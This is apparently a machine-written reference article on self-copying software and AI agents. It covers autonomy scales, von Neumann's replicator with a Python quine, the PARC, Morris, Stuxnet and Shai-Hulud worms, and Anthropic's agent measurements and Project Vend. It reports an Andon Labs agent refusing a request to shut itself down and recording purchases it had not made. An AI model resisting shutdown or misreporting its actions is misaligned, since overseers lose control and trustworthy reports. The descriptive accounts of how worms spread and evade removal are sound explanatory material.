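# Self-copying software agents and robots: how autonomous they are and what follows when they reproduce

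## What makes a machine autonomous, and what counts as reproducing?

A self-copying machine is a program or robot that produces a working copy of itself. The best-known examples are computer worms and viruses. Researchers have also built robots that assemble duplicates of themselves from prepared parts, populations of small programs that copy themselves and evolve in a computer's memory, and AI systems that copy their own files and run the copy. People describe many of these machines as autonomous because they work with little or no human direction.

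Autonomy and reproduction are separate properties. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way around a room but doesn't make copies of itself. A single line of code can print its own text and do nothing else. Most of the machines people argue about have some of each, and the arguments often depend on what the speaker means by "autonomous" or "reproduce".

A software agent is a program that pursues a task, usually for somebody, without waiting for an instruction at every step. "Bot" is the informal word for one, especially one that works on websites or in chat rooms. A robot has a body with sensors and motors, and a program that connects them. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person starting each copy. A virus copies itself by attaching to another program or file, and runs when its carrier does. The computer or device a copy runs on is its host.

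A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. By doing this repeatedly, it can answer a question or write code. Its weights are the file of numbers that holds what it has learned, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The model itself produces only text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and carries out the actions its output describes, such as opening a web page or running a command. A language model connected to tools in this way is an AI agent.

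### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) present two current definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A backup program that starts every night at two o'clock arguably fits OpenAI's definition, because it works without help. It clearly does not fit Anthropic's, which requires the system to choose its own method, because a programmer fixed every step in advance.

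The older definitions came from people who wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. In 1995 Pattie Maes, a pioneer of agent research at MIT's Media Lab, described autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex and changing environment, "sense and act autonomously" in it, and so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) approved of the definition's mention of goals but doubted that it excluded even a payroll program.

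Their own definition says an autonomous agent is situated in an environment and is part of it. The agent senses that environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own ...", and its actions affect what it will sense later. The payroll program fails two of these conditions, because the cheques it prints do not normally change the data it reads next, and because it runs once and then sits idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects it continuously might well pass.

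Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" includes goals that somebody else designed into the agent, so a thermostat qualifies. It senses the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and thereby changes the temperature that it senses next. Its agenda is to keep the room at the temperature set on the dial. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and put the thermostat at the low end of agency, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". Humans, with many senses and conflicting drives, are at the high end. Computer viruses are somewhere in between, and the same paper lists them as one of three classes of software agent.

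A definition of autonomy that includes both thermostats and people can't be very informative about any particular machine, but it does shift the discussion from whether a thing is autonomous to how autonomous it is and in what respect.

Several recent papers try to place autonomy on a scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by what the user still does. Their running example is a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, shares the work, and can take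 over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the research and asks about the user's preferences, and the user can comment but cannot take over. At level 4 the user only gives approval, for instance by supplying a password or signing off a consequential step. At level 5 the user can only watch a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

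Products on sale already span this range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at levels 4 and 5. It uses "autonomy" to mean technical automation without a human in the loop, not that the software has a will of its own.

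Autonomy is different from ability. Feng and colleagues note that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can use only a calculator has a good deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same distinction in a scheme for organizations, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its owners allow it to do. A high capability score informs the owners' choice of how much to allow but does not determine it. The distinction matters for self-copying software because a program with little ability can still spread without human control.

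Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted their scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It has six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy. The third is called "partial autonomy" and describes a system that can carry out a range of automated tasks while the person in charge stays engaged and ready to take control. This report uses the phrase more broadly, for any machine that acts without human direction in some respects but depends on people in others, such as its goals, hardware or power. A browser agent at level 5 is partially autonomous in this sense, although it is far above the third level on their scale.

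The broader meaning is necessary because a single scale hides differences in what agents control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also places agents on a sliding scale and warns that people cede more control as a system moves up it. The five levels of Feng and colleagues describe how a user and an agent interact during one task. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request that starts the task, so even a level 5 agent gets its goal from outside. The levels also leave out who pays for the electricity or rents the computer. Two agents could both be at level 5 even if one ran on its owner's account and the other found computers for itself.

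Four questions keep these matters apart. The materials come from the definitions above, while the arrangement is this reference's own.

1. Does it run without step-by-step direction? This is the common core of all the definitions, and it is nearly the whole of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean by autonomy.
2. Does it choose its own means? Anthropic's wording turns on this. A machine chooses its means if it selects among different ways of reaching a goal according to what it finds, including ways that its designers did not list. A fixed rule with two outcomes does not qualify.
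3. Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? Franklin and Graesser require an agent to act over time but leave open who keeps it going. For a program the needs are processor time, memory and a network connection. For a robot they are energy and spare parts.
4. Does it set its own goals? Maes's agents get their goals from designers, and a level 5 agent gets its goal from a user. An agent that breaks a goal into smaller ones has chosen means. It sets its own goals only if the main aim, too, came from no one else.

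The answer to each question can fall between yes and no, and a yes to one implies nothing about the next. Machines often do well on the first question and poorly on the last.

### A description used twice

People long considered reproduction one of the traits that separate living things from everything else. An article in Scientific American retells a possibly apocryphal story in which René Descartes assured Queen Christina of Sweden that animals were a form of mechanical automaton. The queen pointed to a clock and told him to see that it produced offspring.

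The mathematician John von Neumann began treating machine self-reproduction as a technical problem in the late 1940s. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he was motivated by an asymmetry between factories and organisms. Factories are more complicated than the things they make, so machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation, but organisms produce other organisms and seem to grow more complex over time without limit. Von Neumann suspected that above some threshold of complexity, a machine could build its equal or better. He presented the theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks edited the book, published in 1966 after von Neumann's death.

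Self-copying poses a logical problem. Suppose a machine carries a complete set of plans for itself and builds whatever the plans show. The plans are part of the machine, so a complete set would have to include plans of the plans, plans of those, and so on forever. If the set omits the plans themselves, the regress stops, but the machine then builds a child that has no plans and so cannot reproduce.

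Von Neumann's way out was to use one description in two ways. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list the four parts of his machine:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose blueprints somebody feeds to it;
- a copier, B, which duplicates blueprints;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
- a set of blueprints, f(A + B + C), which describes the other three parts and leaves itself out.

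The controller first starts the constructor, which follows the blueprints to produce a new A, B and C. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the blueprints mark for mark without acting on them. The new machine receives the duplicate. In symbols, A + B + C + f(A + B + C) has produced another A + B + C + f(A + B + C), and the second can do what the first did. There is no regress, because the copier can duplicate the blueprints without a description of them.

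Von Neumann worked this out in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their states at each time step by the same rule, which depends only on the states of the cell and its neighbors. Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* puts the machine's size at between 50,000 and 200,000 cells, each with 29 possible states. Sipper also notes that the scheme closely anticipated biology. In living cells, too, the genome is used both as instructions for making proteins and as a text to duplicate, and biologists worked out those mechanisms only in the following decade.

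The whole idea fits into one line of Python, a common programming language:

`a='a=%r;print(a%%a)';print(a%a)`

When run, the program prints exactly those 31 characters. The half before the second semicolon stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `a`. That text is the description. The half after the semicolon builds and prints the output. When `%` stands between two pieces of text, Python treats the left one as a template and fills its gaps with the right one. In a template, `%r` marks a gap to fill with a text in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for an ordinary percent sign.

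The expression `a%a` uses the same description in two ways. Python interprets the `a` on the left as instructions to write `a=`, leave a gap, and write `;print(a%a)`, which is the working half of the new program and forms the offspring's body. Python then copies the sixteen characters stored in the `a` on the right into the gap, in quotation marks, without acting on any of them, and this copy serves as the offspring's blueprint.

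The division matters because a program's offspring inherit changes to its description but not changes to its body. You can see this by adding the remark `#hi`, which Python ignores because it starts with a `#` sign. If you add it to the very end of the line and run the program, the output is the same as before, without the remark, because `#hi` was in the body but not in the description. If you instead put `#hi` at the end of the stored text, just inside the closing quotation mark, the program that comes out has the remark both in its stored text and at the end of the line, and so does every later generation.

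Most practical self-copying programs do not need this trick, because the computer can both run the file on the disk as a program and copy it as data. A worm only has to get its own file, or the equivalent in memory, onto another host and running there. A third design has no stored description. Sipper describes machines, first proposed by Richard Laing in the 1970s, that inspect their own structure to produce a description while they build from it.

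### What the surroundings supply

The line of Python only prints characters on a screen. Somebody must save and run them before anything further happens, and even then the program relies almost entirely on the Python interpreter, the operating system, the processor and the power station. One might object that no program ever reproduces itself, because the computer does the reproducing.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a study of whether language models could count as alive, argues that depending on its surroundings does not disqualify a program as a self-replicator, because nothing replicates without outside help. Citing Sipper's survey, Hintze describes the idea that a self-replicator must build itself entirely from scratch as a common misunderstanding. A biological virus brings little besides its genes, and its host provides the building blocks, the metabolism and the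 copying machinery. Humans need a mate and certain amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Von Neumann's automaton relies on the rules of the grid it runs on.

Something can depend on outside machinery and still reproduce, but the kind of dependence matters. The useful distinction is whether the thing itself does something that brings the copy about. A page on a photocopier contributes only the pattern of its ink, and few people would say that it reproduces. A virus particle attaches to a cell and gets its genes inside, and the cell's machinery then makes more of the virus.

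Artificial replicators also differ in how much of the copying they do themselves and how much their environment does for them. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped von Neumann's requirement that the machine be able to build anything, and found a loop of 86 cells that only copies itself. By 1993 James Reggia and colleagues had reduced such loops to five cells. But a smaller machine is not necessarily more independent, because the cells it is built from may be more complicated. Sipper quotes Michael Arbib, who built a self-reproducing automaton from much more complicated cells than von Neumann's, as saying that simple cells require an enormously complicated machine, while complicated cells allow a simple one. Similarly, a program can duplicate a file in two lines because the operating system supplies the rest of the code.

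A machine's autonomy depends on the kind of surroundings it needs as well as the amount. Nobody can cut off sunlight, but a program that runs on other people's computers relies on hardware that the owners can switch off.

### Copies that differ

Exact copying is enough for reproduction in the everyday sense, but biologists usually also want the copying to allow evolution. Hintze takes a widely used definition of life from the biochemist Gerald Joyce, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", then drops the word "chemical" and tests the rest of the definition. Darwinian evolution requires that things reproduce, that they vary in ways their offspring inherit, and that some variants leave more descendants than others.

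Evolution stops if any one of these conditions is missing. Engineers often improve bus timetables by a kind of artificial selection, in which a computer generates many variants, keeps the best, alters them and repeats. The variation is heritable and the better variants leave more successors. But, as Hintze points out, a timetable cannot copy itself, so an outside program does all the reproducing. An AI agent that duplicates the file holding its weights does replicate, but every number in the copy is the same, so its descendants have no differences for selection to act on.

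Some researchers use "replication" for exact duplication and "reproduction" for copying that yields variety. Sipper draws this distinction but reports that most of the field ignores it. It is simpler to treat the two words as synonyms, as the majority does, and ask about variation separately. That gives four questions about reproduction, and this arrangement is again the reference's own.

1. Does it make a working copy? The copy has to do what the original does, and the original has to have brought it about. For an AI agent, a second weights file that never runs falls short, and so does a harness with no model to call on.
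2. Can the copy make copies? A constructor that left out the blueprints would produce a child that works perfectly well and is sterile. Hintze, in the same spirit, counts only those offspring that can themselves reproduce.
3. How much of the work do the surroundings do? No replicator answers "none". The answer should name what the surroundings supply and who controls it.
4. Are differences between copies inherited? The test is the one with `#hi`. Alter one copy and see whether its descendants carry the alteration.

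The list omits differences in reproductive success because they are a property of a population, and each question on the list is about a single machine and its offspring.

### Two simple cases

Neither a thermostat nor a file that its user copies, such as a recipe in a document, is a self-copying machine. The table shows what each one lacks.

| Question | Thermostat | Recipe file copied by its user |
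|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes. It switches the heating all winter with nobody present. | No. It does not run at all; a person opens it. |
| Does it choose its own means? | No. It has one action and one rule, and the manufacturer fixed both. | No. |
| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | No. The household supplies the power and the repairs. | No. The user supplies the disk and looks after it. |
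| Does it set its own goals? | No. A person sets the temperature. | No. It has none. |
| Does it make a working copy? | No. A factory makes thermostats. | No. A perfectly good copy appears, but the user and the operating system make it. |
| Can the copy make copies? | It makes none, so the question does not arise. | No. The user can copy the copy, which is a different thing. |
| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | All of it. | All of it, apart from supplying the pattern. |
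| Are differences between copies inherited? | It makes no copies, so there is nothing to inherit. | Yes. Halve the sugar in one copy, and every copy of that copy has half the sugar. |

The thermostat gets its only yes on the question that the definitions of autonomy share, which is why Franklin and Graesser had to include it. Its answer in the second row is debatable. The question there is meant to exclude choosing between two settings by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it switches on or off. A modern thermostat may also learn when the family gets up, but that would merit at most a "slightly".

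People pass on the recipes they like, so the better variants leave more copies (last row of the recipe's column). Like the bus timetable, the recipe file has both heritable variation and differences in success, but it does not reproduce, because a person who wants a copy starts every act of copying.

Suppose the document also contained a hidden instruction that copied itself into the other documents on the disk whenever somebody opened the file. The answers to "Does it make a working copy?" and "Can the copy make copies?" would both change to yes. The file would carry a virus, although each infected document could spread it only after a person opened that document.

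## How autonomous are ordinary computer worms?

Unlike the document virus, a worm can spread without anyone opening a file. Once it is running on one computer, it finds another, gets in, copies itself there and starts the copy. The original and the copy then both repeat the process.

Some of these steps are much harder than others. A worm can find a host by trying network addresses in numerical order, or by reading the lists of other computers that its current host keeps for everyday use. Getting in is usually the difficult part, because most computers don't let outsiders run programs on them. A malicious worm needs a flaw in the host's software, or a password. After that, it can use the host's own network services for much of what remains.

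Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, argues that whether a program is called a worm should depend on how it spreads, because its purpose and effects are sometimes hard to judge. The first programs called worms were office experiments that entered only machines set up to accept them.

### Moving and multiplying

Creeper, one of the first programs to travel between computers by itself, ran on one machine at a time and did not multiply. Bob Thomas wrote it in the early 1970s at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a company that helped build the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount in *The "Worm" Programs* that Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, transfer itself and its files there, and carry on running. Programmers call such a program a mobile agent.

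A mobile agent moves when one computer sends a copy of it to another and the original then shuts down. It goes through every step of a worm's cycle and adds only the shutdown. Without that step, the number of running copies can double at every round. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes did replicate, and a companion program called Reaper moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

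A program that copies itself is much harder to remove than one that only moves. Stopping the one computer that holds a mobile agent stops the agent, but a worm can lose most of its hosts and spread again from the rest. Copying matters much less to autonomy, because a program that moves may have just as much control over where it goes next as one that multiplies.

### The Xerox PARC worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared one of the first local networks. At night most of the Altos were idle except for running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp began to think of them as a single machine with 100 processors, "in search of a program to run". They named their programs worms after the "tapeworms" that run loose in a computer network in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

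A PARC worm was a computation spread over several machines, and the part on each machine was called a segment. Every segment stored the worm's intended number of segments and a list of the others, and the segments regularly exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting, the rest removed it from the list and one of them searched for a replacement. It tried the network addresses in ascending order, checking whether each machine was free. A machine running the memory test replied that it was. The segment then sent the idle machine a request to restart and load a program over the network, which Alto computers could already do, and gave itself as the source.

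Shoch and Hupp's worm could not force a machine to take part. An Alto in use would not restart on a request from the network, and users could reclaim their machines at any time by restarting them. Shoch and Hupp also left out code for writing to local disks, because people sometimes left disks in idle machines.

The simplest worm, called the Existential worm, had no task except to stay in existence. Each segment shut itself down after a random time so that the others would have to replace it. Later worms had tasks. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another made wake-up calls by telephone and kept the list of calls in every segment so that no single crash could lose it. Others divided the drawing of animation frames among machines or tested the network connection between every pair of machines, using as many as 120 Altos. Some worms ran for weeks.

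Early in the project, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm quickly loaded its program onto the machine, started it and crashed the machine again. Some of the worm's segments were running on machines behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had worried that something like this might happen and had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that made every segment halt. They used it to stop the worm, which left 100 machines down around the building.

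Their best guess was that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code failed. The worm did more damage than a working one would have, because it was programmed to keep searching until it had enough working segments, and no new segment ever worked.

The opposite fault left too many healthy segments running. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the repeater comes back on, there are two worms of two segments each. Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by adding further checks, and they wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limits. No worm acquired an aim of its own in these incidents; each acted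 on bad information while following its instructions to maintain a set number of segments.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, companies and government laboratories. The worm ran on two families of computers that used the Berkeley version of Unix. It got in by exploiting flaws in common utility programs, guessing passwords, and taking advantage of machines that let certain others log in without a password. It then placed a small starter program on the new machine, and that program fetched and ran the rest of the worm.

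Spafford, who studied the decompiled code, found nothing in it that would deliberately damage a system, but also no mechanism to halt the spread, such as the emergency packet at PARC. Even Morris, the worm's author, could no longer direct it. At 3:34 the next morning, a friend he had telephoned posted an anonymous warning with brief advice on stopping the worm. The message took more than a day to get through because the network was overloaded and many sites had disconnected themselves.

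Morris did not intend the worm to overload computers. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same host, and if so, one of the two, picked at random, would quit. But an administrator could exploit this by running a decoy that always claimed to be a copy. Apparently to defeat such decoys, Morris made one copy in seven skip the check. Spafford calls these copies "immortal" and notes that they kept running even when they met another copy.

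Since about one in seven arriving copies became immortal, the number that built up on a machine depended on how often new copies arrived. The University of Pennsylvania had no vulnerable machines, but its logs recorded 210 infection attempts in 12 hours. On a vulnerable computer, 210 arrivals would have left about 30 immortal copies, all using processor time and trying to infect other machines. At the University of Utah, repeated infections pushed one machine's load average, roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn, to 100 within about an hour. The load average on such a machine normally stays below 10 at night. Princeton's main computer reached a load average of 68 and crashed.

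The check was also faulty, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by members of the MIT team that took the worm apart. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, each looked for an existing copy and found none. They then all tried to become the copy that later arrivals would contact. One succeeded, and the others kept running, undetectable by later checks. The exchange between copies could also time out on a slow machine, and each extra copy slowed the machine further, making another failure more likely. Even a copy that lost the draw worked through its lists of targets and many password guesses before it quit. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that the worm spread much faster than its author expected and that people noticed it because of this.

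"With Microscope and Tweezers," an MIT analysis of the 1988 Internet worm, calls the program a virus because it had no connected segments and took over running processes much as a biological virus takes over cells. Spafford replied that a definition for computer professionals shouldn't require a degree in biology, and his term, "worm," has prevailed.

Almost every account says that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a number that Eichin and Rochlis trace to a television crew's visit to MIT on the evening of November 3. Two of the university's computing managers said the internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines had the worm. The host count came from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, but the 10% was "a pure guess". Some journalists multiplied the two and explained that they had done so, while others reported at least 6,000 infected machines.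 By the following June, the figure had appeared in GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, as "up to 6,000 computers".

Spafford's figure is less than 5% of the machines, which would be under 3,000. That may be too low. An early message from Stanford that Eichin and Rochlis quote reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus, so Stanford alone would account for a large part of Spafford's total. Neither figure comes from a full count, and the evidence supports only "some thousands". GAO adds that university experts removed the worm from most sites within two days and that it did no permanent damage, though it used up a lot of computing and staff time.

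### Stuxnet and Shai-Hulud

Later worms, such as Code Red and WannaCry, went through the same cycle but got into computers in other ways. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is more relevant to autonomy because its makers could not count on reaching their target machines. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the network that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. People carried the worm to that network on USB sticks, probably without knowing it. On each computer, it checked for the Siemens control software and equipment that the plant used. If it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. Otherwise, it went on copying itself and did little else.

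Nobody could give Stuxnet orders inside the plant, so its makers had to program every decision in advance. It seemed to choose its target because they had specified what the target looked like and what to do on finding it. A plant with different equipment would have come to no harm. The makers also tried to limit the worm's spread. An infected USB stick was supposed to pass it to no more than three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012. It still spread far beyond Natanz, and by the end of September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

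Shai-Hulud is a recent example of an ordinary worm. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm ran on that person's computer and searched it for passwords and access keys. If it found keys to an npm account, it used them to publish infected versions of the other packages that the account's owner maintained. The worm then spread to people who installed those packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages were compromised. A second version followed in November 2025 and affected several hundred packages. This version tried to delete the user's files on some computers where it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen.

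Shai-Hulud falls between the definitions of a virus and a worm. It attached itself to packages, as a virus would, and ran only when a person or an automatic build system installed one. It still makes sense to call it a worm, because it published its own copies, and the people who installed them were doing their normal work and did not have to open or pass on anything unusual. Existing software handled much of its spread. Morris's program had to find each computer and break into it, while npm delivered Shai-Hulud to computers that requested the package, and the installation software started it.

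### Spafford's test for life

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) compares computer viruses with living things, testing them against each of nine properties of life listed by J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin. Spafford adds that many of the comments may also apply to worms.

Viruses did well on four of the nine criteria. They store a description of themselves, interact with their environment, keep working on a wide range of machines and grow in number. They nearly met two more. Life is a pattern in space and time rather than a particular object, and so is a virus if a computer's memory counts as space. The parts of a virus also depend on one another, as an animal's do, although a programmer can take a virus apart and put it back together, and it will still work.

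Spafford is unsure whether computer viruses count as self-reproducing. They clearly multiply, but the computer does the copying, so he treats the computer as the agent. Otherwise, he argues, the blueprints for a Xerox machine would also count as self-reproducing, because someone could follow them to build the machine and then use it to copy the blueprints.

But the blueprints, unlike a running worm, do nothing until somebody decides to use them. The worm starts the copying itself, so it is more like the virus particle that enters a cell than the page on the photocopier.

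Spafford concluded that computer viruses have no metabolism. A computer of the time used the same amount of electricity whether it was running a virus, a game or nothing, so the virus could not be said to consume any. Modern processors, however, draw less power when idle, so a busy worm does add to the electricity bill, though the computer's owner still pays it.

Viruses also showed little evolution. Some rewrite their own code from one copy to the next to avoid detection, but their behavior stays the same, and a person designed the rewriting method. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined into a form unlike either parent, which usually could not reproduce. Programmers wrote the other new variants.

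The paper concludes that viruses are not alive, and that no refinement could make them so without drastically changing what we mean by life. More relevant to autonomy is its observation that programmers put in the behavior that looks most like an animal's, usually to make the virus harder to find. Viruses hide, mark a disk so that copies of the same virus leave it alone and, in the case of DenZuk, seek out and overwrite a rival virus.

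### The eight questions

The table gives the answers for three of the worms.

| Question | PARC worms | Morris worm | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes, sometimes for weeks. | Yes. After the release even its author could not direct it. | Yes, once somebody has installed an infected package. |
| Does it choose its own means? | No. It had one way to search and one way to load a copy. | No. It tried several ways in, and Morris had written them all. | No. |
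| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | Partly. It replaced lost machines with idle ones. | Partly. It took processor time on other people's computers. | Partly. It took access keys as well as processor time. |
| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | Yes, apart from the night of the crashes. | Yes. | Yes. |
| Can the copy make copies? | Yes. | Yes. | Yes, if the new host holds keys to a package. |
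| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | Most of it. Idle machines agreed to load the worm and fetched it by a standard procedure. | A good deal. The host's own software let the worm in and built its starter program. | Most of it. The registry delivered the copies and the installation software started them. |
| Are differences between copies inherited? | Yes. A new segment was usually a copy of the running program, current data included. | Changes to the program files would be. Immortality was not, because each copy drew its own random number. | Changes to the program would be. |

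Worms do better on the third question than a thermostat, which cannot replace its power supply. A worm that loses a host can find another, and the PARC worms did so routinely. But a worm still depends on other people to buy, power and repair every machine it uses.

People are most likely to dispute the second answer. Morris's worm could use only the attacks he had written for it, although it had several and used whichever worked, which looks like choosing. Eichin and Rochlis point out that one attack worked on only one of the two types of computer the worm targeted, and that when this attack failed, the worm could not try a version for the other type because Morris had never written one. To save time, the worm sometimes tested whether a machine accepted a certain kind of log-in connection, and skipped the machine if it did not. This rule was meant to weed out computers that did not run Unix,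 but it also made the worm skip vulnerable mail servers, including one at MIT. The program had no way to detect the mistake or correct the rule.

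## How autonomous are AI agents working on the internet?

An AI agent reads the result of each action before it chooses the next one, so it can sometimes catch the kind of mistake that made Morris's worm skip vulnerable mail servers.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout page is failing. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with an action for one of those tools, such as opening the server's error log. The harness opens the log, adds the contents to its record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model. The model's next reply may be to open the code that the log mentions. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of another action. The model keeps no memory between replies, so each step depends on the harness's record of the earlier ones.

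People can control this loop in several places. The shop owner sets the goal, decides which tools the agent gets, and can interrupt the agent or close the program. The harness can require approval for every action, only for risky ones, or for none. Somebody pays for each call to the model through an account, which the company that runs the model can block.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use these controls in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Anthropic timed each "turn", which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These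 longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

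Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of the cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches.

Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on very simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower. But some companies may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

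Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing too. It also cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This evidence is weaker, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the five hours is how long a person would need, and a model may do the same work much faster.

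These figures describe the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. Agents in other businesses can have more freedom. According to the AI Agent Index, companies set up their office agents at levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale, where a person is closely involved, but the agents run at levels 3 to 5 once in use.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, chose when to reorder and answered customers on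 the office chat system. Andon Labs's staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius could decide how to run its shop, but it often chose badly, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It later announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was handing them out again. It also once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, although it had no body.

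A second account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when Claudius ran on newer models and had a web browser and better cost records. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

People still stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase because it had no way to pay suppliers. An employee stopped it from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law bans. Claudius also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive of the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

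By mid-2026, Andon Labs had agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café's agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says these businesses have no human decision-makers, but Andon Labs is the legal employer of the San Francisco shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

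Results have been mixed. When about 25 journalists at Fortune tried another of Andon Labs' agents, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the deadline. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand over to a human, but Andon Labs can switch off the software whatever the model replies.

In August, the agent at the San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, somebody first had to remind the agent of the rules it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes the September visit of a reporter, who found no customers and a business losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses but describes the staff as content. An agent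 can evidently keep a shop open for months without making a profit.

### Copying by permission

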